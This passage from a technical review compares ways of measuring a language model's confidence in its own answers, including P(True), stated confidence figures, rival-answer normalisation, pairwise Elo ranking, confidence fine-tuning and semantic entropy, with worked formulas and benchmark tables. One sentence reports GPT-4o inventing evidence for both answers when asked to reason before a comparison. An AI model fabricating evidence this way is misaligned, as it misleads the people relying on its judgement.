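The plots can't establish it, though, because, like calibration error, they don't show how the answers inside a crowded bin are ordered. The study also summarises each plot by the correlation between confidence and accuracy across bins, weighting every non-empty bin equally, so a bin with five answers counts as much as one with 950.

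P(True) has a different problem when the answer has to follow a given document. Agnimo and colleagues used RAGTruth, a collection of responses in which human annotators marked every passage that the source document contradicted or did not support. P(True) had an AUROC of 0.63 for Llama-2-13B and was uninformative for Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B. For Llama-2-13B, counting the tokens in the response gave an AUROC of 0.75, because longer responses more often contained an unsupported passage.

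P(True) may measure something different from what the labels record. RAGTruth can count a true statement as a hallucination if the document doesn't mention it, so a model's answer of "True" can be factually correct but still be marked wrong. Agnimo and colleagues also found that the ranking of their 46 methods on one dataset barely predicted the ranking on another (a rank correlation of about 0.1, where 1 would be perfect agreement). Good results for P(True) on trivia are therefore a poor guide to how it will do on summaries.

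All of these models are well behind the frontier. The largest is gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and the tests that report AUROC figures for P(True) use models with at most 14 billion parameters. GPT-6 Astra doesn't return the log probabilities required for such a test, and we largely don't know how well the continuous score works for the best current models.

### P(True) compared with stated confidence

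Users of a closed model can always ask it to write down a confidence figure instead. Ou and colleagues tested both methods on four models, which gives twelve comparisons. Each cell has the AUROC of P(True) first and that of verbalised confidence second:

| Model | TriviaQA | GSM8K | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.650 / 0.577 | 0.375 / 0.547 | 0.703 / 0.660 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.858 / 0.731 | 0.640 / 0.593 | 0.636 / 0.658 |
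| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.523 / 0.604 | 0.481 / 0.474 | 0.357 / 0.410 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.487 / 0.518 | 0.632 / 0.466 | 0.530 / 0.468 |

P(True) was ahead of the other form of self-assessment in seven of the twelve comparisons, but several of the gaps were well within the margin of error, especially on HumanEval. Its clearest win was on TriviaQA with Qwen3-4B. When Qwen3-1.7B wrote out its reasoning before answering, P(True) was ahead on all three sets, with 0.691 against 0.575 on GSM8K. Both forms of self-assessment were far behind methods based on agreement among several sampled answers, which reached about 0.9 there.

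The two methods may not have judged the same answers. For an uninformative score, the area under the accuracy-rejection curve equals the model's accuracy. With Llama-3.2-1B on TriviaQA, this area was 31% for P(True), which was almost uninformative, but only 19% for verbalised confidence, even though it ranked answers better. The answers judged by verbalised confidence were probably less accurate, so the gap between 0.523 and 0.604 need not come from the scores.

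Müller and colleagues found that stated confidence also failed on long scientific answers. Models repeatedly gave the same few high numbers, and for the instruction-tuned models these numbers were unrelated to accuracy. The gpt-oss models' stated confidence was slightly better on the hardest questions.

The continuous P(True) score doesn't reliably beat written confidence figures, which take only a handful of values. If coarseness were the main problem, it usually should. Similarly, the token probabilities in Merdjanovska and colleagues' experiment ranked answers worse than much sparser scores did.

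### Why a model misjudges its own answers

One reason is that the wrong answers a model writes are mostly ones it finds plausible. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia and gives Sydney a probability of 60%, Canberra 35% and Perth 5%. If a human test-writer offers Sydney and Perth as the wrong options, a judgement based on these probabilities ranks Canberra above Perth, one of the two. But if 100 answers sampled from the model match the probabilities, 60 are Sydney and five are Perth, so Canberra outranks only five of the 65 wrong answers, or 8%. The model's beliefs are the same in both tests, so the drop from 50% to 8% comes entirely from the choice of wrong answers.

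Kadavath and colleagues suggested that a model's own answers lie near its boundary between valid and invalid. They also observed that models tend to overrate the plausibility of their own samples.

The Australian example also shows how a single false belief can produce both the answer and the verdict. When asked whether Sydney is the capital, the model draws on the same knowledge that produced "Sydney", not on a record of how sure it was when it wrote the answer. Kadavath and colleagues note that in their setup the model can't even distinguish its own answers from someone else's. Extra decimal places would only report the false belief more precisely, and asking again would mostly produce the same verdict.

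Errors that don't come from a stable belief should be easier to catch. For example, a slip in a calculation may look wrong on a second reading because nothing in the model's knowledge supports it. Phalod offers a similar explanation for the gap between the two benchmarks: a model may detect that its reasoning is shaky but miss a fluent false statement. TruthfulQA deliberately collects questions that invite such statements. Phalod presents this explanation as an interpretation, since the benchmarks differ in many other ways.

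By the simple formula above, the AUROC of 0.886 for Qwen2.5-7B on ARC-Challenge would mean that the model firmly believed 23% of its errors, and the 0.667 on TruthfulQA would mean that it firmly believed 67%. These figures are rough, because confidence comes in degrees and ties may account for part of the shortfall in AUROC. Still, one would expect the share to be higher on TruthfulQA, because it tests popular misconceptions.

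Long answers may add a further difficulty. When the model judges its own 2,000-token response, the prompt contains an extended argument for the conclusion, and text that argues for something at length is often followed by agreement. This effect would produce scores near 1 for right and wrong answers alike, as polarisation would, but none of these studies tests it directly.

### Whether judging is easier than answering

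A good argument on the other side is that an answer is often easier to check than to find. Finding the factors of 8,633 takes some work, but anyone can check them by multiplying 89 by 97. If the same is true of models, P(True) should be able to catch many of the errors a model makes when it answers, and should get better at this as models improve.

Kadavath and colleagues suggest that models' ability to verify answers improves faster than the quality of the answers. They base this on their own results, in which self-evaluation improved with model size. If the ability to judge had only kept pace with the ability to answer, they would have expected less improvement, since a better model's mistakes are presumably harder to spot.

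Some of the newer results support them. Between Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy on ARC-Challenge rose from 49% to 60% and the AUROC of P(True) rose from 0.765 to 0.886, while the AUROC of the averaged likelihood did not change. In the comparison by Ou and colleagues, P(True) ranked answers better for the larger model of the family in four of six cases. The exceptions were Qwen3 on HumanEval and Llama 3.2 on TriviaQA. Size alone is not enough, since DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B is slightly larger than Qwen2.5-7B and did far worse.

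The result for Qwen2.5-7B probably overstates how well the model judges answers it would write itself. Phalod's test used the answer with the highest average likelihood, which seems to have been a poor way to choose. On ARC-Challenge, the summed likelihood had a much lower AUROC than P(True) (0.753 against 0.886), but its error rate, averaged over every possible share of answers kept, was almost the same (0.154 against 0.143). A score that ranks answers less well can only come that close if more of its answers are correct to begin with. P(True) was therefore partly detecting mistakes caused by the selection rule, which the model might not have made if it had answered another way.

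Even so, the argument explains why the method works as well as it does on short factual questions. An AUROC above 0.8 means that the model usually gives its correct answers a higher P(True) than its wrong ones, which couldn't happen if the answer and the verdict always shared the same mistake.

### A test that would separate the two faults

To test whether coarseness is the problem, researchers would need to score the same answers twice, once with the probability the model assigns to "True" and once with a true-or-false verdict obtained by thresholding that probability at 0.5. The model's knowledge, the prompt and the answers would be the same both times, and only the granularity would differ.

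The two readings agree about every pair in which the verdicts differ. They can disagree only about pairs with the same verdict, which the hard reading ties. Let a be the share of those pairs that the probability reading orders correctly, with any remaining ties counted as half. Then

AUROC(probability) − AUROC(hard) = P(same verdict) × (a − ½)

In the earlier example of 1,000 answers, the hard reading had an AUROC of 0.70 and half of the pairs had the same verdict. The outcome of the test depends on a:

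| Same-verdict pairs in the right order | AUROC of the probability reading | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.85 | The verdict discards useful information |
| 50% | 0.70 | The probability adds nothing to the verdict |
| 30% | 0.60 | The finer differences are misleading |

Only the first row would support the claim that the hard reading is coarse. In the second row, a low AUROC would have to come from the model's judgement, or from probabilities so polarised that they had lost their detail before anyone reduced them to a verdict. Counting exact ties in the unrounded logit margins would help to distinguish these two causes. If the margins differ but their order is random, the score is uninformative even though it takes many values.

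In the example, the model said "True" to both answers in 90% of the same-verdict pairs. The test therefore mostly measures the order of scores near 1, which Müller and colleagues expect to be only noise. A value of a close to ½ among those pairs would support them, and a much higher value would show that polarised scores can still be useful.

The closest published comparison seems to be in the benchmark by Agnimo and colleagues, which includes P(True) and a black-box version of it, presumably the sampled version that LM-Polygraph uses for closed models. On RAGTruth with Llama-2-13B, the black-box version had an AUROC of 0.67, against 0.63 for the version that reads the token probability. The coarser score did slightly better, although it should do worse if coarseness is the problem. But this is one model on one dataset, the labels don't quite match the question, and the two versions may differ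 in more than how they turn verdicts into numbers. Finer grades helped in *B-CARE*, but they were a separate model's ratings of evidence, so that result doesn't show whether P(True) is coarse or mistaken either.

The full test would not require running a language model again. Müller and colleagues have published the confidence scores for their 685,000 responses, and the data archive that Yeom and colleagues describe holds more than a million labelled answers with six P(True) values for each. Someone with those files could threshold every score at 0.5 and compare the two AUROCs.

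## Ways to obtain a finer score

A finer scale is useful only if the extra values help to separate correct answers from incorrect ones. Some methods recover detail that rounding or a one-word verdict threw away. Others collect new evidence by sampling more answers or asking more questions, and several work even when a model returns only text:

| Method | Access needed | Extra model calls per answer | Source of the extra detail |
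|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking by logit margin | Token probabilities | 1 | Differences lost in rounding |
| Averaging N verdicts | Text only | N | Variation between runs or prompts |
| Showing the model its own samples | Token probabilities | About 5 | Alternative answers |
| Dividing by confidence in rival answers | Token probabilities (a weaker version needs only text) | About 10 | P(True) of the rivals |
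| Multiple choice between grouped samples | Token probabilities | 3 to 9 | Alternative answers |
| Weighting confidence digits | Token probabilities | None | Digits the model almost wrote |
| Comparing pairs of questions | Text only | 5 to 15 | Comparisons with other answers |
| Training for graded confidence | Trainable weights and marked answers | None after training | Records of past correctness |
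| Semantic entropy | Text only | 5 to 10 | Spread of the sampled answers |

### Keeping the detail in the verdict

The fix that takes the least compute is to sort answers by the logit margin without applying the sigmoid, which needs the same single query as P(True). A service that returns log probabilities is enough, because log p("True") − log p("False") equals the margin. The margin ranks answers in the same order as an exact P(True), so any improvement comes from breaking ties that rounding created.

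Search engines that score documents with language models have the same problem, and *Reliable Evaluation Protocol for Low-Precision Retrieval* (2025) proposes computing their scores at higher precision. A user who receives only the finished score can't do this. In *Probabilistic Relevance Decisions for Semantic Retrieval* (2026), 97% of the relevance scores OpenAI returned in one test and 78% in another were exactly zero, and nobody can work out the margin from a stored zero.

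The margin also can't be calculated exactly when one of the two words is missing from the list of most probable tokens. In that case, *ReGround* (2026), which matches reviewers' comments to passages in a paper, uses the log probability of the option that the model wrote. That number shouldn't be ranked alongside margins because it measures only one option. It is safer to substitute the log probability of the least probable token on the list for that of the missing word. If "False" is missing, it can't be more probable than that token, so the result is a minimum for the margin.

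Sorting by margin helps only if the differences between large margins carry information, and Müller and colleagues doubt that they do. *TASR* (Kieback, Amadasun and colleagues, 2026), which presents a rule for when a question-answering system should stop reading more documents, offers some indirect evidence against them. The models in the study rated their own confidence from 1 to 5, and 96.5% of the ratings were 5. The researchers also measured the gap in log probability between the two most probable tokens at the start of each answer. For Qwen 3.6-27B, this gap averaged 6.71 for correct answers and 3.96 for incorrect ones.

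If there were only two possible tokens, those gaps would correspond to probabilities of 0.999 and 0.98, so a range that looks saturated still contained useful information. But the gap is between possible answers, not between "True" and "False", and the 500 answers came from only 100 questions.

Kieback and colleagues turn their margins into probabilities with isotonic regression, which fits a step function that never decreases to the data. All margins on the same step get the same probability, so this can create ties again. Sorting by the original margin avoids them.

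When token probabilities are unavailable, a user can collect several verdicts and average them. Repeating the same prompt is most useful with a model that reasons before it gives a verdict.

Rewording the prompt can add information too, if different wordings lead to different mistakes. However, polarised scores stay coarse after averaging. If three wordings give an answer scores of 0.999, 0.998 and 0.002, the average is 0.67, and most answers will end up near 0, ⅓, ⅔ or 1. Averaging the margins preserves finer differences, but one extreme margin can outweigh the rest, as when margins of 3, 3 and −9 average −1.

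Direct tests of averaging over reworded true-or-false prompts are scarce. The closest evidence is from Merdjanovska and colleagues, who averaged the confidence figures from four samples. This took four times as much computation as a single figure and spread the scores over many more values, but AUROC rose by only 0.017, so most of the new values did little to improve the ranking.

### Judging an answer alongside its rivals

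An answer that seems plausible alone may seem less so next to a better one, so Kadavath and colleagues show the model five of its own samples before it judges one of them. Unlike the plain prompt, this one also shows how often each answer came up.

The samples helped less with long answers than with short ones, perhaps because two correct programs rarely look alike, so it is hard to tell which samples agree. Combining the samples with 20 worked examples gave the best Brier scores.

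Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, have the model judge each rival answer in a separate prompt. They argue that models are suggestible, meaning that a model with little knowledge of a subject tends to accept whatever claim the prompt contains. It might give 60% to the claim that an actor was born in 1980 and another 60% to the claim that he was born in 1990. To correct for this, they divide the answer's P(True) by the total for all the candidates:

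normalised score = P(True) / max(1, P(True) + Σ w(c) × P(True of rival c))

The weight w(c) is small for a rival that repeats another rival or doesn't contradict the answer. A separate, much smaller language model estimates these weights.

Dividing an answer's P(True) by the sum of its own score and its rivals' scores can separate answers that have the same P(True). Suppose two answers both have a P(True) of 1.00. If the scores of the first answer's rivals add up to 0.05, its normalised score is 0.95. If those of the second answer's rivals add up to 1.50, its normalised score is 0.40. The full method, DINCO, averages the normalised score with the share of sampled answers that agree with the one being judged.

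Wang and Stengel-Eskin also counted ties in P(True), using Qwen3-8B's answers to 1,000 TriviaQA questions. In 33.0% of all pairs of answers, the two scores were identical, as would happen if about 57% of the answers shared a single score. The strictest threshold that accepted any answers still accepted 24% of the wrong ones. This is strong evidence that the probability reading, although continuous by definition, can be coarse in practice.

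With DINCO, 99.8% of the pairs had different scores, and AUROC rose from 0.817 to 0.879. Normalising alone raised it to 0.853. The comparison doesn't include a ranking by logit margin, which might have given part of this improvement from the original query.

P(True) had more room for improvement on SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions. With OpenAI's GPT-4.1, its AUROC was 0.644, against 0.786 for DINCO. The probability that the model gave to its original answer did slightly better than DINCO, at 0.800, and needed no further queries. The text-only version of DINCO did worse than P(True), at 0.605.

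*Clustered Self-Assessment* (Cao, Kojima and colleagues, 2026) puts all the candidate answers in one multiple-choice question. The model first generates the answer to be judged, then up to eight more samples in the main experiment. A small language model groups answers with compatible meanings. Each group becomes one option, and "None of the above" comes last. The confidence score is the probability of the letter for the original answer's group.

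Removing the extra samples turns the method into P(True), so the researchers could measure directly what the rivals add. They also tried listing every sample as its own option, without grouping. These are the AUROC figures for Natural Questions:

| Model | Full method | Without grouping | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.846 | 0.778 | 0.729 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.837 | 0.748 | 0.731 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.850 | 0.741 | 0.785 |
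| Qwen3-14B | 0.853 | 0.742 | 0.799 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.840 | 0.765 | 0.783 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.843 | 0.787 | 0.609 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.821 | 0.766 | 0.659 |

On TriviaQA, the full method scored between 0.924 and 0.940, and P(True) between 0.737 and 0.890. Two extra samples were enough to compete with some methods that used sixteen.

Without grouping, the multiple-choice version did worse than P(True) for three of the seven models on Natural Questions. Options with the same meaning split the probability between them, which is the problem P(True) was designed to avoid.

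The Qwen3 and Gemma models in this test were base models, whose scores tend to be less polarised than those of tuned models. The gain therefore probably came more from including rival answers in the prompt than from spreading out scores that were bunched together. The gain is also a little surprising, because Kadavath and colleagues found in 2022 that adding "none of the above" made their models less accurate and worse calibrated.

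Wang and Stengel-Eskin object to showing the candidates together because a model can easily make probabilities in one prompt add up to one, which hides the inconsistency they want to detect. The results of Cao and colleagues suggest that a joint prompt can still work very well, but the two teams used different models. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) found that the way confidence scores are measured can change which one looks better, even on identical answers.

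### Using the probabilities of confidence digits

A model that writes "95%" also gave some probability to other digits. Merdjanovska and colleagues use these probabilities to replace each written digit with an average:

confidence = 10 × Σ d × P(tens digit is d) + Σ d × P(units digit is d)

Here d runs from 0 to 9. Suppose the tens digit is 9 with probability 0.8 and 8 with probability 0.2, and the units digit is 5 with probability 0.7, 0 with probability 0.2 and 8 with probability 0.1. The averages are 8.8 and 4.3, so the score is 10 × 8.8 + 4.3 = 92.3, instead of the 95 given by the most likely digits.

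P(True) is also a probability-weighted average, with "True" counted as 1 and "False" as 0. Digit weighting averages over about a hundred possible grades instead of two.

The formula is approximate because the service returns probabilities for the units digit only given the tens digit that the model wrote. For example, if a model is equally likely to write 90 or 85 and writes 9 first, the next digit will be 0. The formula then gives 85 + 0 = 85, although the true average is 87.5. The researchers accept this error because the tens digit matters most. The method also requires each digit to be a separate token.

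This method needs no extra call. For Qwen3-32B, it raised the number of distinct values from 8 to 630 on the film reviews of SST-2, and from 11 or 12 to between 1,466 and 2,227 on the other three datasets. Because this gave more possible thresholds, the system could reach 98% accuracy on SST-2 by rejecting 28.1% of the sentences instead of 39.7%.

The ranking improved much less. Average AUROC across the four datasets rose from 0.661 to 0.670, and the stepwise area under the accuracy-rejection curve rose from 0.713 to 0.736. One would expect this if the main benefit was a better choice of thresholds.

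The rank correlation between the old and new scores on SST-2 also suggests that digit weighting broke ties and left the rest of the order almost unchanged. The correlation was 0.93, which Merdjanovska and colleagues take as a sign that the two scores differ in a meaningful way. But when a share s of the old scores are tied at one value, a new score that only breaks those ties can't have a correlation above √(1 − s³) with the old one. More than half of the old scores were exactly 95%, so the limit here is about 0.94, close to the observed correlation.

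### Asking which of two answers is safer

If a model labels 780 of 1,000 answers "True", the labels don't rank those 780 by confidence. In *Language Models Prefer What They Know*, Shrivastava, Kumar and Liang (2025) obtain a ranking by showing the model two questions with its answers and asking which it is more confident about. Each reply is still a choice between two options, but it can rank one answer above another when the model would label both "True".

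They pair each question with up to 15 randomly chosen others and treat each comparison as a match between two players. The results can be inconsistent, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, so simple sorting won't do. One solution is the Elo system from chess. Every question starts with a rating of 1,000, and the predicted chance that question i beats question j is

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((s(j) − s(i)) / K))

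where s is the rating and K is a constant. After each match, the winner's rating rises by K × (1 − P) and the loser's falls by the same amount, with P as the winner's predicted chance. If K is 32, the first match moves the two ratings to 1,016 and 984. The winner would then have a 91% chance in a rematch, so a second win would change the ratings much less than an upset would.

The researchers also tried the Bradley-Terry model, which fits all the ratings at once, and TrueSkill, which tracks how uncertain each rating is. The three methods gave similar results.

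The tests used 14 sets of multiple-choice questions and measured the area under a curve of accuracy against the share of questions answered. "Direct" means a single written confidence score, and "self-consistency" combines answers and scores from 15 samples. The table shows the gain from pairwise comparison in percentage points:

| Model | Gain over direct scores | Gain over self-consistency |
|---|---|---|
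| Llama 3.1 405B | 6.1 | 4.9 |
| GPT-4 | 4.1 | 1.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.2 | 0.8 |
| GPT-4o | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.1 | −0.1 |
| Average | 3.5 | 1.7 |

More than half of the average gain over self-consistency comes from Llama, and without Llama the average gain is 0.9 points. Shrivastava and colleagues also report the best of the three rating methods for each model, which slightly favours pairwise comparison. But they broke ties in the written scores at random, so the comparison doesn't depend on how anyone draws a curve between sparse points.

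Llama's scores kept improving with more comparisons per question, but GPT-4o's stopped improving after ten. Asking GPT-4o to reason before each comparison made its scores slightly worse, because it sometimes invented evidence for both answers. When GPT-4o saw only the questions, without its answers, and was asked which was harder, the area under the curve fell from 87.2% to 81.9%, so the comparisons depend on more than question difficulty.

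The ratings are relative to the other questions in the batch, so one answer ranks highest even if all of them are wrong. An editor who wants to check the 50 most doubtful answers can use the ranking immediately, but setting a threshold for "90% likely to be correct" requires a set of answers that someone has already marked as correct or incorrect. Rating a single new question also requires earlier questions to compare it with.

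### Training a model to use more of the scale

Someone who can retrain a model may be able to make its written confidence more informative. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, train a model on questions with known answers. After each answer, they read the probability q(i) that the model gives to each confidence figure i from 0 to 100, and apply the penalty

loss = Σ q(i) × (y − i/100)²

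where y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. If an answer has a chance η of being correct, the expected penalty for a confidence of c is

η(1 − c)² + (1 − η)c² = η(1 − η) + (η − c)²

The first term doesn't depend on c, so the penalty is smallest when c is as close as possible to η. For an η of 0.667, the best figure is 67%. The total loss is an average over all the figures, so it is lowest when the model puts all its probability on 67%.

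A perfectly trained model could therefore give at most 101 different scores, and digit weighting would add nothing because the model would give one number all the probability. Even when it wrote 67%, it would be completely certain which number to write, so token probabilities near 0 or 1 need not mean extreme confidence in the answer.

Li and colleagues trained three models with seven or eight billion parameters on one set of questions and tested them on that set and four others. Average calibration error fell from 0.277 to 0.108 for Llama, from 0.378 to 0.287 for Qwen and from 0.439 to 0.188 for Ministral. AUROC also improved, by up to 14.4% over the best competing method.

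The method suits reasoning models less well because it trains only the final confidence score. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) applied it to Qwen3-14B and found that, among responses that also mentioned a confidence score in their reasoning, 28.0% gave a final score that differed from it by more than 20 points. In one typical case, the reasoning ended at about 60% and the final score was 20. The paper's own method, which trains the model on its whole response, reduced such mismatches to 0.1%.

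Reinforcement learning can train a model's reasoning and confidence together, but it works only on confidence scores that the model already produces. Wang and colleagues prove that how strongly training encourages or discourages a score is proportional to how often the model produces it. If the right score for a hard question is 30% and the model gives that score once in 1,000 attempts, training barely reinforces it.

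Their remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of fine-tuning before the reinforcement learning. The model answers each training question 50 times, and each response gets a target halfway between the share of correct responses and its own result (1 if correct, 0 if incorrect). If 30 of the 50 are correct, the correct ones get a target of 0.8 and the incorrect ones 0.3. The researchers then choose equal numbers of responses for every target value, because 61% of the targets would otherwise be 0 or 1.

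On eight mathematics benchmarks, this first step raised the AUROC measured after reinforcement learning from 0.824 to 0.863 and lowered calibration error from 0.145 to 0.086. On eight benchmarks outside mathematics, it raised AUROC from 0.694 to 0.713. Fine-tuning alone almost halved the original model's calibration error on these other benchmarks but lowered its AUROC from 0.657 to 0.612.

Wang and colleagues also varied the scale that the model could use, which gives a rare direct test of how many grades are worth having. The table shows AUROC on the mathematics benchmarks:

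| Scale | Possible values | Reinforcement learning only | With CalibSFT first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low, medium, high | 3 | 0.736 | 0.796 |
| Whole numbers from 0 to 9 | 10 | 0.790 | 0.841 |
| Probabilities in steps of 0.05 | 21 | 0.818 | 0.861 |
| Probabilities in steps of 0.01 | 101 | 0.818 | 0.863 |

Increasing the scale from three values to ten helped a lot, but increasing it from 21 to 101 hardly helped. With CalibSFT, however, the 101-value scale gave the lowest calibration error, at 0.086, compared with 0.121 for the 21-value scale, which uses steps of 0.05.

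This kind of reward does not always produce concentrated scores. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) assigns a reward of 2p − p² to a correct answer with confidence p and −p² to an incorrect one. Wang and colleagues found that an algebraically identical reward left confidence on a few high values, but in Guo and Gu's study the confidence digits moved away from the maximum, and calibration error fell from 0.383 to 0.049.

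The model did more than lower all its confidence scores. Its Brier score fell from 0.504 to 0.166, while 35.8% of the answers were correct. Giving every answer a confidence of 0.358 would produce a Brier score of 0.230, so the trained scores must separate correct from incorrect answers to some extent. The two teams used different training questions, and the result may depend on how much a model's confidence varies at the start.

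### Measuring the spread of sampled answers

Semantic entropy doesn't ask the model to judge anything. A user samples several answers, groups those with the same meaning, and measures how evenly they spread over the groups. *Intent Factored Generation* (2025) gives the formula for samples with equal weight:

H = −Σ (n(c) / N) × log(n(c) / N)

Here n(c) is the number of answers in group c, and N is the total number of answers. Computing the score requires only the answers' text and a second model to compare their meanings. The score adds information about how the model's answers vary, but it is the same for every answer to a given question.

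It is also discrete. Five samples can form groups in only seven ways:

| Sizes of the groups | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0 |
| 4, 1 | 0.50 |
| 3, 2 | 0.67 |
| 3, 1, 1 | 0.95 |
| 2, 2, 1 | 1.05 |
| 2, 1, 1, 1 | 1.33 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.61 |

The five samples for the third US president, with Jefferson twice and three other names once each, have an entropy of 1.33. The two lowest entropies that five samples can give are 0, when all five agree, and 0.50, when four agree. If a model gives the same answer 90% of the time, all five samples will agree in 59% of cases, and the question will get the same score as one that the model always answers the same way.

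Researchers typically use about ten samples, according to *SENECA* (2026). Ten samples allow at most 42 different values. When Wang and Stengel-Eskin scored answers by agreement among a hundred samples, 17% of pairs still had the same score.

Small samples also make entropy estimates too low on average, because they miss rare answers. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) shows this for the usual sample sizes and proposes a correction, and *SENECA* proposes another. Even if it is accurate on average, a correction based only on group sizes gives the same score to questions whose samples form groups of the same sizes.

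Weighting the groups by token probabilities breaks some ties between questions. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) describes a version in which each group's weight comes from the likelihoods of its answers, so two questions with the same group sizes can have different scores. If the weights add up to one, though, every question whose answers all fall into one group still has an entropy of zero, so the largest tie remains. Kernel language entropy uses degrees of similarity between answers instead of strict groups.

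A model can also explore alternatives within one long response. In *Read Your Own Mind*, Podolak and Verma (2025) tested this with DeepSeek R1-32B on 270 questions. They made the model reason for longer by adding "Wait" whenever it was about to stop early, then asked for an answer and a confidence figure. The AUROC of the stated confidence rose from 0.56 with no reasoning to about 0.88 with the longest reasoning, the same as semantic entropy from ten short answers.

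Reasoning also made the answers more accurate, so part of this rise could reflect a change in the mistakes the model made. The 126 factual questions are a cleaner test because 200 tokens of reasoning raised accuracy on them only from 51% to 53%, while AUROC rose from 0.66 to 0.84. A separate model that read only the reasoning could largely reconstruct the stated confidence, which suggests that this confidence summarises the alternatives that came up in the reasoning.

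Podolak and Verma conclude that the model has no hidden sense of its own confidence before it explores. Their results support this for written confidence figures from one model, but not for language models in general. In Yeom and colleagues' experiments, Qwen3-8B wrote no reasoning before its verdicts, and its P(True) still ranked answers well.
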